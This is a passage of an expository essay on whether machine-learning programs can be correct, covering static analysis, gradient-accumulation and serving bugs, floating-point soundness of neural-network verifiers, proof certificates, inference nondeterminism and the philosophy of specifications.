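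An analyser can look for numerical errors using the interval arithmetic that verifiers apply to neural networks. If the logits lie between −100 and 100, their exponentials can be as large as 2.7 × 10^43, which exceeds the limit for 32-bit floating-point numbers, so the analyser raises an alarm.

The repaired softmax is harder to analyse. The largest logit also lies between −100 and 100, so plain interval arithmetic gives a range of −200 to 200 for the difference between a logit and the largest one. The analyser then raises a false alarm because it does not use the fact that no logit can exceed the largest. To prove the program safe, it must track that relationship. It must also record that one of the shifted logits is exactly 0, or it will raise another false alarm, this time about division by zero.

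No analyser can correctly decide for every program whether it could crash, because such an analyser would also solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. A sound analyser therefore raises false alarms or gives up on some safe programs. AdaCore notes that automatic provers have particular trouble with floating-point arithmetic, which machine-learning programs use almost everywhere.

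### The gradient-accumulation mistake

A program can pass all these checks and still compute the wrong number. In October 2024, programmers found such a mistake in widely used code for training language models.

Training code computes a gradient, which measures how the loss changes with each parameter, and uses it to update the model. Large batches give steadier gradients but need more memory. Gradient accumulation reduces the memory needed by splitting a large batch into small ones, adding up their gradients and then updating the model once. The update should match the one the full batch would produce.

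Suppose one small batch has 10 tokens with a mean loss of 2.0, and another has 90 tokens with a mean loss of 1.0. The full batch has a mean loss of

(10 × 2.0 + 90 × 1.0) / 100 = 1.1.

The faulty code took the mean of the two means, which is 1.5. It gave each token in the short batch a weight of 1/20 and each token in the long batch a weight of 1/180, so a token in the short batch had nine times as much influence on the update. If both batches had contained 50 tokens, the two calculations would have agreed.

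In *Bugs in LLM Training* (2024), Daniel and Michael, who develop the training library Unsloth, credit the researcher Zhaofeng with the discovery in 2021 and Benjamin Marie with its rediscovery. Many people had blamed rounding errors, but using more precise numbers did not remove the discrepancy. When Daniel and Michael removed the division by the number of tokens, the loss curves with and without accumulation matched, which showed that the division caused the discrepancy.

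Their proof that the faulty loss is always too high assumes that every text has the same total loss, regardless of length. If the 10 tokens had a mean loss of 1.0 and the 90 tokens a mean loss of 2.0, the faulty code would still return 1.5, which is below the correct average of 1.9.

It is less clear how much the mistake harmed trained models. Daniel and Michael compared the parameters of small fine-tuning updates trained with and without accumulation. The distance between them was 0.020 to 0.029 with the faulty code, compared with 0.007 from rounding alone, because computers can get slightly different sums when they add numbers in a different order. But Daniel and Michael do not report whether the resulting models performed worse.

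The fix for Hugging Face's Transformers library, given in *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024), is to add up the losses of all the tokens and divide once by the total number of tokens. The company acknowledged that the issue had been in the library for some time. *PyTorch, Gradient Accumulation, and the dreaded lack of reproducability* (muellerzr, 2024) describes the Unsloth report as showing critical issues in most training frameworks.

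No array had the wrong shape and no number was undefined, so an analyser for run-time errors could not detect the mistake. But programmers could find it without knowing the right loss for any text, because they knew that two ways of running the program should give the same result. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing, and it works only for relations that somebody thinks to check.

### Crashes and silent errors in bug studies

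Morovati and colleagues say that crashes are the most common symptom of bugs related to machine learning. Crashes are probably overrepresented in collections of reported bugs, though, because people notice a crash immediately but may never notice a silent error.

Researchers can avoid this bias by inserting bugs themselves. In *How Do Implementation Bugs Affect the Results of Machine Learning Algorithms?* (2019), Leotta, Olianas and colleagues made 1,308 faulty versions of two programs, a small neural network and a logistic regression, by changing one line in each version. They ran every version on nine datasets, for a total of 11,772 runs. About 22% of the runs crashed, raised an error or failed to finish, and 7% ran normally but had a different accuracy from the original program. The other 71% had the same accuracy as the original, often because the program never reached the changed line.

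About three in four of the runs with a visible effect failed openly, and the rest failed silently. The true share of silent errors could be higher, because a bug that changed some probabilities without changing the accuracy would have counted as harmless. Of the 799 runs whose accuracy changed, 112 were more accurate than the original. About 1% of the bugs did serious damage only on rare datasets. One logistic-regression bug lowered accuracy by 85 percentage points on one dataset and by 4 on another.

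These bugs were random changes to single lines, so the proportions may not match those of programmers' actual mistakes. Jiang and colleagues studied 88 real errors but chose only silent ones, so their sample cannot show how common crashes are. Of these errors, 32% originated in user code, 32% in training frameworks, 12% in mathematical operations, 12% in hardware, and 8% in compilers.

Hardware faults limit what any proof about a program can guarantee. Hoare noted that full confidence requires the program, the compiler and the hardware all to be correct. *SDCs in the Wild* (2026) reports that graphics processors may pass general stress tests and still corrupt data on particular training inputs. ByteDance, which trains large language models, now looks for such processors by replaying the exact computation that went wrong, and has dealt with 40 incidents this way.

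### Checks before and during training

A silent error also occurred during the training of BLOOM. The developers divided most of the model's layers among 384 graphics processors, but gave each processor a full copy of some small layers. These copies should have stayed identical, but a bug in an optimisation library limited the size of updates to them on only one processor, so they drifted apart. The loss looked normal, and the developers did not notice the problem for 10 days.

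The harm appears when somebody merges the copies into one model. Jiang and colleagues reproduced the bug in a small language model and found that merging changed the test loss by 2.7% after 2,000 training steps and by 4.7% after 4,000.

To find such errors sooner, they built TrainCheck, which infers rules that hold throughout training and the conditions under which they apply. It infers them from recorded runs of example programs that people believe to be correct, such as those in a library's official tutorials. One rule is that copies of a layer on different processors must be equal unless the program has divided that layer among them. TrainCheck then monitors a new training run and reports any violation.

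Jiang and colleagues tested TrainCheck on 20 real silent errors that they had reproduced. It detected 18 of them within one training step of the cause. Methods that watch the loss, accuracy and similar signals together found 2, and the shape checkers found 1, in which a program discarded all but the first item of each batch. TrainCheck missed an error that made training stop too early and another that corrupted a saved copy of the model. It also helped find six previously unknown bugs in training libraries.

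TrainCheck learns its rules from example programs, so if the examples contain the same mistake as the new program, it may learn the mistake as a rule. This could easily have happened with gradient accumulation, since most frameworks had the problem. TrainCheck also stores only a short code for each tensor, so it can check whether two tensors are equal but not whether a loss should be 1.1 or 1.5.

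*torchtest2* (Gwardys, 2026) needs no example program and runs up to 18 checks on a single batch before training starts, typically in about a second. One check replaces the first item in the batch with a copy of the second and confirms that the outputs for the other items stay the same. An untrained classifier should give each of C classes a probability of about 1/C, so another check confirms that its log loss is close to ln C, or 2.3 for ten classes. The tool also checks that every adjustable parameter receives a gradient and that the loss falls when the model trains repeatedly on the same batch.

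Gwardys inserted bugs into 191 models from families that were not used to develop the tool. The tool detected 78% of the bugs, while a tool that monitors training detected 48%. The first tool also found a real bug in a published image classifier, whose prediction for one image depended on the other images in the batch.

The results on real errors are much less encouraging. Only 3 of 28 PyTorch bugs that other researchers had collected from the programming forum Stack Overflow, and 3 of the 18 errors in TrainCheck's public collection, were of a kind that a check before training could find. The 78% therefore measures how well the tool finds the kinds of bug it was designed for, which are a minority of the silent errors in these two collections.

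### A sound model behind faulty servers

Silent errors can also occur after training, in the programs that run a finished model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that lowered the quality of answers from its language model Claude in August and September 2025, although the model had not changed.

The first fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer texts. At first it affected 0.8% of requests. A routine change in how traffic was distributed then raised the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. A user's later requests tended to go to the same server, so some people got many bad answers while others got none.

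A second fault was a configuration error that occasionally gave high probabilities to tokens that made no sense in context. Some people who asked a question in English received an answer containing Thai or Chinese characters.

The third fault was a bug in a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for the hardware. Claude picks each token at random from the most probable candidates. To find these quickly, Anthropic used an approximate method that was supposed to make mistakes only among the least probable tokens. The bug sometimes made this method return completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. A workaround for a different problem had hidden the bug until engineers removed the workaround. Anthropic switched to an exact method.

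Anthropic's evaluations did not reveal the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. An average also changes little when a fault affects few requests. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly, and a fault lowers this to 60% for 0.8% of requests. Overall accuracy then falls by 0.24 percentage points. A test with 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 0.95 points, so it would almost certainly miss the change, even if the questions went through the faulty servers. If the fault affected 16% of requests, accuracy would fall by 4.8 points, which the same test would probably detect.

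Anthropic responded with more sensitive evaluations, continuous checks on the servers that users reach, and a specific test for unexpected characters. These measures did not prevent every later fault. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a March 2026 bug in its programming assistant. The program was supposed to delete Claude's old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour, but it kept doing so at every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and automated verification. The fault arose only in sessions that had been idle, and engineers took over a week to find its cause.

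### Simulated data with known answers

Ordinary software tests compare a program's output with the right answer. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2018), in *On Testing Machine Learning Programs*, point out that nobody has a right answer for the parameters that a training program estimates. They add that random variation can hide errors indefinitely in programs that use random numbers.

Simulation lets a programmer test training code against a known answer. The programmer chooses the true parameters, generates artificial data from them and checks whether the code recovers them. *Checking correctness*, from a UBC statistics course, applies this test to Bayesian models. A Bayesian program starts with a prior distribution, which describes plausible values of a parameter before any data are used, and narrows it using the data. If the ranges it gives for the parameter are wrong on real data, the cause may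 be a bug or a model that does not fit the world. Simulated data come from the model itself, so apart from chance, only a bug can explain wrong ranges.

Suppose a program estimates an unknown mean from datasets of 24 measurements each, which vary around the true mean with a standard deviation of 1. The prior is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. After seeing the data, the program should give the unknown mean a variance of 1/25, or 0.04, and hence a standard deviation of 0.2. If the programmer forgets to take the square root and uses 0.04 as the standard deviation, the program still runs and its best estimate of the mean is still correct, so a test of average prediction error would not reveal the mistake.

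To check the code, we draw a true mean from the prior, generate 24 measurements and use the program to compute a range that should contain the true mean with 80% probability. We do this 1,000 times. With correct code, about 800 of the ranges contain the true mean, though the count usually varies by chance between 775 and 825. The faulty program's ranges are a fifth as wide as they should be, so only about 200 of them contain the true mean.

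Some bugs pass this check. If a program ignored the data and always returned the middle 80% of the prior, its range would also contain the true value 80% of the time. We can catch this by checking that the ranges become narrower with more data. If the simulator and the fitting code share a faulty function, their errors may cancel, so it is safer to write the simulator separately. Even a perfect result shows only that the program fits the stated model correctly, not that the model describes real data.

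### Whether not crashing counts as correctness

One might object that the no-crash guarantee is too weak to count as correctness. A spam filter that never finds any spam satisfies it, and so did the gradient-accumulation code. A proof that Anthropic's servers could not crash would not have prevented any of the three faults in 2025.

The main argument for guaranteeing that a program runs without faults is that we can check this without specifying the right outputs. Dividing by zero is a mistake in both a spam filter and an autopilot, so one analyser can check both without labelled examples or knowledge of their purpose. Checking average error, by contrast, requires somebody to supply the right outputs, and a constraint must come from somebody who knows the subject.

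Other checks may depend on the absence of run-time faults. Suppose a program stops training if the loss exceeds 100. If the loss becomes NaN ("not a number"), the comparison "NaN > 100" is false under the usual rules of floating-point arithmetic, so training continues.

These are good reasons to require the guarantee, but not to treat it as sufficient. Pursuing it for its own sake can even do harm. AdaCore warns its users against changing a program merely to get fewer messages from the tools. In the softmax example, a programmer could remove the undefined value by replacing every NaN with 0. For the logits 89 and 0, the program would then return the probabilities 0 and 0. This output would pass a check for undefined values, but the probabilities would not add up to 1, and the class with logit 89 would have a probability of 0 instead of almost 1.

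## Proofs about real numbers and programs that use floating-point numbers

The verifiers in VNN-COMP prove statements about f as a function on real numbers. The inference program computes something slightly different, because it stores each number in a fixed number of bits and rounds after almost every operation. A constraint can therefore hold for f on every input but fail for the program, even if the program never crashes or produces an undefined value.

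The usual 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. Near 100,000,000, the numbers it can represent are 8 apart. The computer cannot store 100,000,001, so it rounds it to 100,000,000, and the result of a sum then depends on the order of the operations:

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

Suppose a neuron adds these three terms and the system accepts an input when the total is above 0.5. In exact arithmetic the total is 1, so a verifier can prove that the system accepts the input, but a program that adds the terms in the first order rejects it.

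Programmers seldom choose the order of arithmetic operations themselves. A graphics processor splits a long sum among many small units and then combines their partial sums. How it splits the sum depends on the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs it processes together. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) point out in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* that ONNX, the standard file format for exchanging networks, does not necessarily fix the order either.

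### Theoretical and practical soundness

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes two meanings of "soundness". A theoretically sound verifier gives correct bounds on the output of f in exact arithmetic. A practically sound verifier gives bounds that contain every output the deployed program might return, whatever order of operations it uses.

Many verifiers also compute with floating-point numbers, and they allow for their own rounding by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. For the first order above, this puts 100,000,000 + 1 in the interval [100,000,000, 100,000,008], and subtracting 100,000,000 leaves [0, 8], which contains both the exact answer and the program's answer. In the second order no step needs rounding, so the interval is [1, 1]. This bound is correct for f but excludes the 0 that a program using the first order would return.

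Szász and colleagues prove that, in general, interval arithmetic covers the program's output if it follows the program's order of operations, but may miss it otherwise. A verifier that used exact arithmetic would also compute 1, so it would do no better. A verifier cannot try every order either, because even ten numbers can be added in more than 34 million ways. Sorting the numbers from largest to smallest does not reliably give the lowest possible total, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding that total is NP-hard.

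Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers in ten configurations: MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN (in three configurations), GCP-CROWN, DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono. They designed the test networks, which classified handwritten digits, to behave very differently depending on the number format or the order of operations. One network was 98.11% accurate with 64-bit numbers and 0.11% accurate with 32-bit numbers. Every configuration wrongly certified some images for a network that failed in the number format the verifier was not using.

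In the tests on the order of operations, all ten configurations handled the easiest network correctly, six failed on a harder one, and all ten failed on the hardest. The harder network misbehaved in one of the eight environments that Szász and colleagues tried. The hardest misbehaved in none of them, so the failures on it concern behaviour that is possible but was not observed.

So none of the verifiers was practically sound, but these networks were built to mislead them. Manino and colleagues provide some evidence about ordinary networks. They translated two VNN-COMP benchmarks into 32-bit C code and re-ran the known counterexamples. For 206 of 208 violated properties, at least one counterexample still worked. This suggests that exact and floating-point behaviour usually agree, but the test covered only violations, not proofs. Confirming a proof the same way would require running every input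 in the domain.

Proofs with room to spare are safer. In 32-bit arithmetic, barring overflow, a sum of n numbers differs from the exact total by at most

(n − 1) · 2^(−24) · (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|),

whatever the order. For 1,000 numbers between −1 and 1, this is about 0.06. If a verifier proves that the exact total is always at least 0.6, the computed total is above 0.5 in every order. For the three numbers in the example, the formula allows an error of about 24, so a margin of 0.5 guarantees nothing. The trouble comes from large terms that cancel. In a deep network each layer may also magnify the errors of the one before, so the margin has to be larger.

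Fixed-point arithmetic stores each number as a whole multiple of a small fixed step. Sums are then exact unless they overflow, so they don't depend on the order of addition. Szász and colleagues mention this as a possible way to achieve practical soundness, though it requires converting the network to a coarser format.

### Verifying the floating-point code

We can try to verify the program itself instead of adding a margin to a proof about f. A software verifier takes C code and, using the computer's rules for arithmetic, searches for an input that makes a stated check fail.

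Manino and colleagues give an example of what such a tool can find. The function SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), never falls as x rises. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, its value is 0.9375 at 15 but 0.93749994 at about 15.0000029. At the second input, the denominator is just above 16, where representable numbers are twice as far apart as they are just below it. The denominator rounds up, which makes the quotient too small. A proof that SoftSign is monotone over the real numbers therefore doesn't hold for the code.

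Manino and colleagues built NeuroCodeBench 2.0 to measure how well software verifiers handle neural networks. It contains 912 C programs with known answers; the stated property holds in 450 of them and fails in 462. They established some answers by trying every possible 32-bit input value, which is feasible when a program has only one input, and others by designing the network so that the answer followed from its construction. For the remaining programs in which the property holds, which came from VNN-COMP, they relied on verdicts about the real-valued networks. The verifiers had 15 minutes of processor time for each program.

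| Software verifier | Correct | Incorrect | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 10 | 853 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 864 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 903 |

On average, the tools were right on 11% of the programs and wrong on 3%. CBMC solved the most, but about a quarter of its verdicts were wrong. All its errors were false alarms, which are less dangerous than PeSCo's mistake of reporting ten faulty programs as safe. ESBMC did best among the tools that made no errors. Everyone who wrote the study helps to develop ESBMC, but they ran the tool without changes and published the benchmark.

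Size is the main obstacle. The average tool solved 42% of the problems about a single small layer, but under 10% in every category of whole networks. The largest network in the benchmark has about 170,000 parameters. The VNN-COMP winner could verify VGG16, which is roughly 800 times larger, as a real-valued function.

Exponentials and other standard functions cause a different problem, because the C language does not fully specify how their results are rounded and leaves the rest to each library. When Manino and colleagues supplied the code of one library, CBMC and Pinaka made almost no errors on the affected programs and kept nearly all their correct answers. CPAChecker and PeSCo gave more verdicts than before, but most of them were wrong.

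Progress has been uneven. After an earlier version of the benchmark exposed a mistake in ESBMC's code, ESBMC's wrong answers fell from 295 to none. On the current benchmark, its 2024 version solved 162 programs, its 2025 version solved 231 but made ten errors, and its 2026 version solved 114 with no errors.

A proof of this kind covers the number format and the order of operations in the C source. It assumes that the compiler preserves them and that the processor follows the standard floating-point rules. It applies only to that code, so a faster version for a graphics processor would need its own proof.

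### One network under several number systems

A proof assistant lets us state theorems about both versions of a network and about how they are related. George, Cruden and colleagues (2026), in *TORCHLEAN*, describe a library for the proof assistant Lean in which a programmer defines a network once, as a graph of operations, and then interprets the graph using different kinds of number. The sum (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 shows what this means:

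| Interpretation of the same graph | Result | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Real numbers | 1 | Mathematical theorems about f |
| 32-bit numbers | 0 | Modelling what a program computes |
| Intervals with 32-bit endpoints | [0, 8] | Bounds that allow for rounding |

The graph fixes the order of operations, so it is clear which sum the theorem is about. TorchLean has two models of 32-bit floating-point numbers. One represents each number by its bits and can run programs. The other treats each operation as an exact calculation followed by rounding, which makes proofs easier. George and colleagues prove that the two models agree for basic arithmetic as long as no result overflows or is undefined.

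The TorchLean paper also proves that its method for computing gradients gives the true derivative in exact arithmetic, provided that the rule for each operation is correct. A related theorem covers the translation from source program to graph, but only for a restricted class of programs. A tensor's shape is part of its type, so Lean rejects the accidental 32 × 32 table of differences described earlier unless the programmer explicitly asks for that expansion.

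The remaining unproved assumptions mostly concern the hardware and its libraries. George and colleagues explicitly assume that the processor behaves like TorchLean's 32-bit model, which nobody has proved for any particular processor. They treat code for graphics processors as an external component to be tested against the model. A theorem about the 32-bit graph therefore applies to the deployed system only if the hardware and its libraries carry out the same operations in the same order.

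Running the bit-level model is very slow. One stage of training a neural controller took about 0.015 seconds in ordinary Python and about 1,212 seconds in TorchLean's 32-bit model, roughly 80,000 times as long. Checked proofs are also harder to obtain. Of 30 robustness problems about handwritten digits, TorchLean's checked methods proved 6, while an external verifier reported 13 as verified, without a check in Lean. The checker for TorchLean's 6 proofs used Lean's fast built-in floating-point numbers, whose behavior can't be analyzed within Lean's logic, so the results are better evidence than an unchecked verdict but not complete proofs that cover every rounding step.

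### Certificates that a small program can check

The verifier may also be wrong about f itself, because verifiers have bugs. We can check a reported counterexample by running the network on it, but when a tool reports that it has proved a property, it usually provides nothing we can inspect.

In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022), Isac, Barrett and colleagues changed the verifier Marabou so that it writes a certificate with each proof. Komendantskaya explains that they did this because verifying a mature verifier directly would be close to infeasible, but a program that only checks the verifier's evidence can be much simpler.

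A small network from their paper shows what a certificate contains. It computes a = x₁ − x₂, p = ReLU(a), b = −2p and y = ReLU(b). The claim is that y never lies between 0.25 and 0.5 when x₁ is between 2 and 3 and x₂ is between −1 and 1. The verifier assumes that y does lie in that range and splits on what each ReLU does:

| Case | Why it is impossible |
|---|---|
| The first ReLU returns zero | This needs a ≤ 0, but a is at least 2 − 1 = 1 |
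| The first returns its input, the second returns zero | Then y = 0, which is below 0.25 |
| Both return their inputs | This needs b ≥ 0, but b = −2x₁ + 2x₂ is at most −4 + 2 = −2 |

For the last case, the certificate is a list of multipliers. The equations can be written as x₁ − x₂ − a = 0, −b − 2p = 0 and a − p = 0. Multiplying them by −2, 1 and −2 and adding the results gives −2x₁ + 2x₂ − b = 0, which leads to the contradiction. The verifier may have searched for a long time to find these multipliers, but the checker only has to multiply, add and compare. The Farkas lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution.

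On ACAS Xu, producing certificates added an average of 5.7% to the running time and succeeded in almost all cases. Checking a certificate was usually much faster than finding the proof. But a certificate has to cover every case the verifier examined, so a proof with exponentially many cases has an exponentially long certificate.

The first checker was a C++ program that used floating-point numbers, so its own arithmetic could produce errors. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024) rewrote it with exact arithmetic in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in prover. They also proved the new checker's core correct, so if the multipliers pass the check, the linear constraints have no solution.

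Komendantskaya calls this the first certified proof checker for neural network verification, but Desmartin and colleagues claim certification only for the core. They proved some of what is needed to show that the whole program handles case splits correctly, and left the rest for later. For example, they proved that the cases cover every possibility. They report that the greater reliability made checking less scalable.

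A certificate that is valid in exact arithmetic shows that the real-valued function f satisfies the constraint, even if the verifier has bugs. It does not account for rounding in the inference program, because its equations describe exact sums. Addressing both verifier bugs and rounding would require a certificate for f and a bound on how far the program's output can differ from the value of f.

### The same prompt on a different machine

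The order of operations can substantially change the output of deployed language models. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) summarises a 2025 comparison of 12 runtime configurations. In that comparison, models that always picked the most probable next token could give different answers to the same prompt when the type or number of graphics processors or the batch size changed. With numbers in bfloat16, accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition varied by up to 9%, and the length of answers by up to 9,000 tokens. Reasoning models gave different text on practically every problem, with differences usually starting within the first 100 tokens.

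The 2024 AIME had only 30 problems, so if the 9% means percentage points, it corresponds to about three problems.

Servers process several users' requests together in a batch. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, following work by Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab, that a calculation can be repeatable for a given batch and still give a different result when the batch changes. A different batch size may lead the library to divide its sums differently. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service. Fixing the random seed does not prevent this, because the seed controls only how the program samples tokens.

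Bfloat16 keeps eight significant binary digits. Between 8 and 16, its values are 1/16 apart, so a program that stores its scores in this format rounds 10.03 to 10 and 10.04 to 10.0625. A tiny difference in an earlier sum can change which of two tokens with close scores ranks higher. The model then continues from different text, and the two answers may have little in common after that point. If each token independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of such a switch, about 63% of 1,000-token answers would contain at least one.

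Higher precision makes these switches rarer. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) notes that using 32-bit numbers for sensitive steps reduces the variation but gives no theoretical guarantee. He and Thinking Machines Lab wrote routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation*, these routines make matrix multiplication about 20% slower and still give different results on different types of processor. The paper's system, ReproFuse, also restricts the arithmetic to a standard operation that multiplies and adds with a single rounding, so it produces identical bits across processor types.

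The variation is harmless for many uses. Two differently worded answers may both be good, and a small change in a spam score matters only near the cut-off. Unlike a proof about real numbers, a held-out test runs the actual program and so includes the effects of rounding. But it measures only the configuration tested, so someone who tests on one type of processor and deploys on another cannot assume that the score will be exactly the same, especially for long chains of reasoning.

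The variation matters more when people need to compare individual outputs. An engineer may be unable to reproduce an output that a user complained about, and a developer comparing two models on a short test may mistake the effect of a different batch size for an improvement. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) cites a method that compares outputs to detect whether a provider has quietly switched to a cheaper or less precise version of a model. This method must distinguish a changed model from ordinary numerical variation.

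Repeatable arithmetic would also make proofs easier to apply. Szász and colleagues expect practically sound verifiers to need strong assumptions about the environment. If the order of operations and the rounding rules are known, interval arithmetic can give bounds that contain the program's actual output. The verifier would have to follow that order exactly, and an engineer who changed it to make the program faster would have to run the proof again.

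## Whether a learned model has a specification to be correct against

A proof about a network needs a stated constraint, and for most of what people ask of learned models nobody has written one. This has led to an argument that such models cannot be correct at all:

1. A system is correct if it agrees with a specification that somebody fixed beforehand.
2. People train a model when nobody can write a specification of the task.
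3. A learned model is therefore neither correct nor incorrect, only more or less useful.

### What a specification does

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Philosophy of Computer Science* quotes Turner's definition: "something is a specification when it is given correctness jurisdiction over an artefact". In practice, this means that we repair a system that doesn't match its specification, whereas we would rewrite a description that doesn't match the system.

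The entry's example is a phone app that blocks annoying calls from call centres. The user's wish is the intention. A specification might require the app to keep a blacklist of call-centre numbers, update it every few days, and block incoming calls from those numbers. A programmer then chooses an algorithm and writes the code, a compiler translates it, and the phone runs the result. Each step, from the specification on, is judged against the one before it.

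A team could instead train a model on calls that users have marked as annoying or welcome. The intention is the same, and the phone still runs a program, but nobody has written down which calls to block. Angius and Plebe (2023), in *From Coding To Curing*, describe this as a shift from writing code to improving, or "curing", the data. They argue that a deep-learning model's behavior depends much more on its dataset than on its algorithms. In their view, such a model is not an implementation under any available definition that ties a system's functions to its designers' intentions. They would judge it by its "experimental computational validity" rather than its correctness.

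### The errors a learned model can still make

In 1950, Turing distinguished errors of functioning, in which a machine fails to carry out its instructions, from errors of conclusion, in which it follows them but still fails at its task. Nir Fresco and Giuseppe Primiero later expanded this into a classification of miscomputation that includes material errors, in which a program violates its specification, and conceptual errors, in which the specification contradicts itself.

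| Error | Blacklist app | Learned app |
|---|---|---|
| Functioning | A faulty chip lets a listed number through | A faulty chip returns a different score from the one the weights prescribe |
| Material | The code ignores the last digit of each number | None, unless somebody has specified which calls to block |
| Conceptual | The rules both block and allow the same number | The same call appears in the data with opposite labels, if the data count as a specification |
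| Conclusion | A call centre switches to an unlisted number | The app blocks a call from a hospital |

The argument against correctness rests on the second row. Errors of functioning are still possible because a finished network is itself a specification for the machine that runs it. Its weights and architecture determine the right output of every calculation, apart from rounding. For example, Anthropic's engineers could call the compiler bug in Claude's servers a fault without defining a good answer to any user's question.

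The encyclopedia distinguishes mathematical from physical correctness in a similar way. Mathematical correctness is a relation between a program and its specification, and it can be proved before the program runs. Physical correctness also depends on the machine. The philosopher James Fetzer argued in 1988 that no proof about a program can guarantee physical correctness, because the machine may malfunction, so we have to establish it by observation. A learned call filter can be physically correct or incorrect like any other program, but people dispute whether the function it computes has a specification to agree with.

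### Correctness as a probability

Software-testing researchers have kept the word "correctness" for learned models by turning it into a quantity. In the notation of Zhang and colleagues, the probability that a model h is right about a future input x is

E(h) = Pr[h(x) = c(x)],

where c(x) is the true label. They call the share of right answers on a test set the model's "empirical correctness". A model can then be 97% correct.

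The definition still presupposes a standard, because it contains c. Nobody can write out c for photographs of dogs, but people can usually tell what c(x) is for a particular photograph. Software testers use the word "oracle" for any means of telling whether an output is right, so people can act as an oracle for most photographs even without a specification. Conversely, a program that computes the trillionth digit of π has a complete specification, but a tester may have no independent way to check its answer.

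We can therefore call individual outputs wrong even when nobody can write a general rule. We cannot do so when the oracle has no fact to report. If people disagree about whether a comment is offensive, and nothing would settle the disagreement, then c(x) does not exist for that comment and the probability is undefined.

Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2023), in *Hazards in Deep Learning Testing*, call correctness a "non-absolute requirement" for learned models. They consider bugs tolerable as long as their proportion stays within a given statistical limit. A model that gets one input wrong usually gets many similar inputs wrong for the same reason, so finding more of them is of little use in itself. They want testers to look for errors that help improve the model. Of the 30 software-engineering papers they reviewed, 21 did not improve the model against any of the requirements they considered.

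Ghamizi and colleagues define correctness only for new inputs from the same distribution as the training data. If call centres change their habits, then under this definition the learned app is as correct as before but generalises poorly, whereas under Zhang and colleagues' definition it becomes less correct.

Neither definition refutes the claim that correctness means agreement with a prior specification. A requirement of at least 97% accuracy on a stated distribution can be such a specification, because it can be set before training. If the model reaches only 95%, the developers have to improve the model. If they lower the requirement to 95%, they are only describing what they built. A learned model can thus be correct or incorrect as a whole, although a single wrong prediction does not violate the requirement.

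The international standard ISO/IEC 25059, a quality model for AI systems, similarly defines functional correctness as the degree to which a system "provides the correct results with the needed degree of precision" (ISO/IEC, 2023). This is much weaker than functional correctness in program verification, where a program either meets its specification or does not. The wording comes from a 2011 standard for software in general, so the idea that correctness has degrees did not originate with machine learning.

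The standard notes that AI systems do not usually provide functional correctness "in all observed circumstances", because a certain error rate is expected. This explanation fits the definition badly. If functional correctness is a matter of degree, a system that is right 97% of the time has a great deal of it, and lacks it only in the all-or-nothing sense. ISO lists a draft second edition that will replace the 2023 text.

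### Specifications for part of a task

People can't write a complete specification for many tasks, but they can usually specify part of the task. Local robustness is one partial specification. Bollig also mentions fairness, which might require that a network's loan decisions not depend on sensitive features. If the decision changes when only the applicant's sex changes, the network violates this requirement, however accurate it is. A network that satisfies the requirement may still make poor loan decisions. A partial specification can therefore show that a model is incorrect, but not that it does the whole task correctly.

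Ordinary software often lacks a complete formal specification too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is practically impossible to formally specify a highly complex program that interacts with other systems and users. Turner also acknowledges that engineers sometimes revise a specification because it costs too much to meet or does not express what the client wanted.

A programmer can also specify one part of a network exactly and leave the rest to training. Velez-Ginorio, Amin and colleagues built the programming language Cajal for this purpose (*Compiling to linear neurons*, 2025). In one task, a network receives a picture of a handwritten digit. If the digit is a 1, the network should return the picture unchanged, and otherwise it should turn the digit into a 1. The programmer writes the "if", and the network learns through training how to recognize a 1 and how to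 turn other digits into a 1.

Cajal's compiler represents "true" as the vector (1, 0) and "false" as (0, 1), so the function NOT becomes a matrix that swaps the two entries. The choice of vectors matters because if the compiler used the single numbers 2 for "true" and 5 for "false", a function that always returns "true" would need a weight w with both 2w = 2 and 5w = 2, which is impossible. Velez-Ginorio and colleagues prove that the compiled neurons always return the vector for the value that the source program returns, so the neurons are correct in the traditional sense, with the source program as the specification.

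The theorem does not cover the trained parts. A trained test for a 1 might return (0.8, 0.2), which is neither true nor false. A linear "if" would then blend the two possible results in those proportions, whereas the source program always chooses one.

### Networks written from a complete specification

Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026), in *Spec2Weights*, studied small networks that have a complete specification. They described each task, such as the checksum that detects mistyped card numbers, to a language model in plain language. The language model then wrote a program that set every weight of the network, without data or training.

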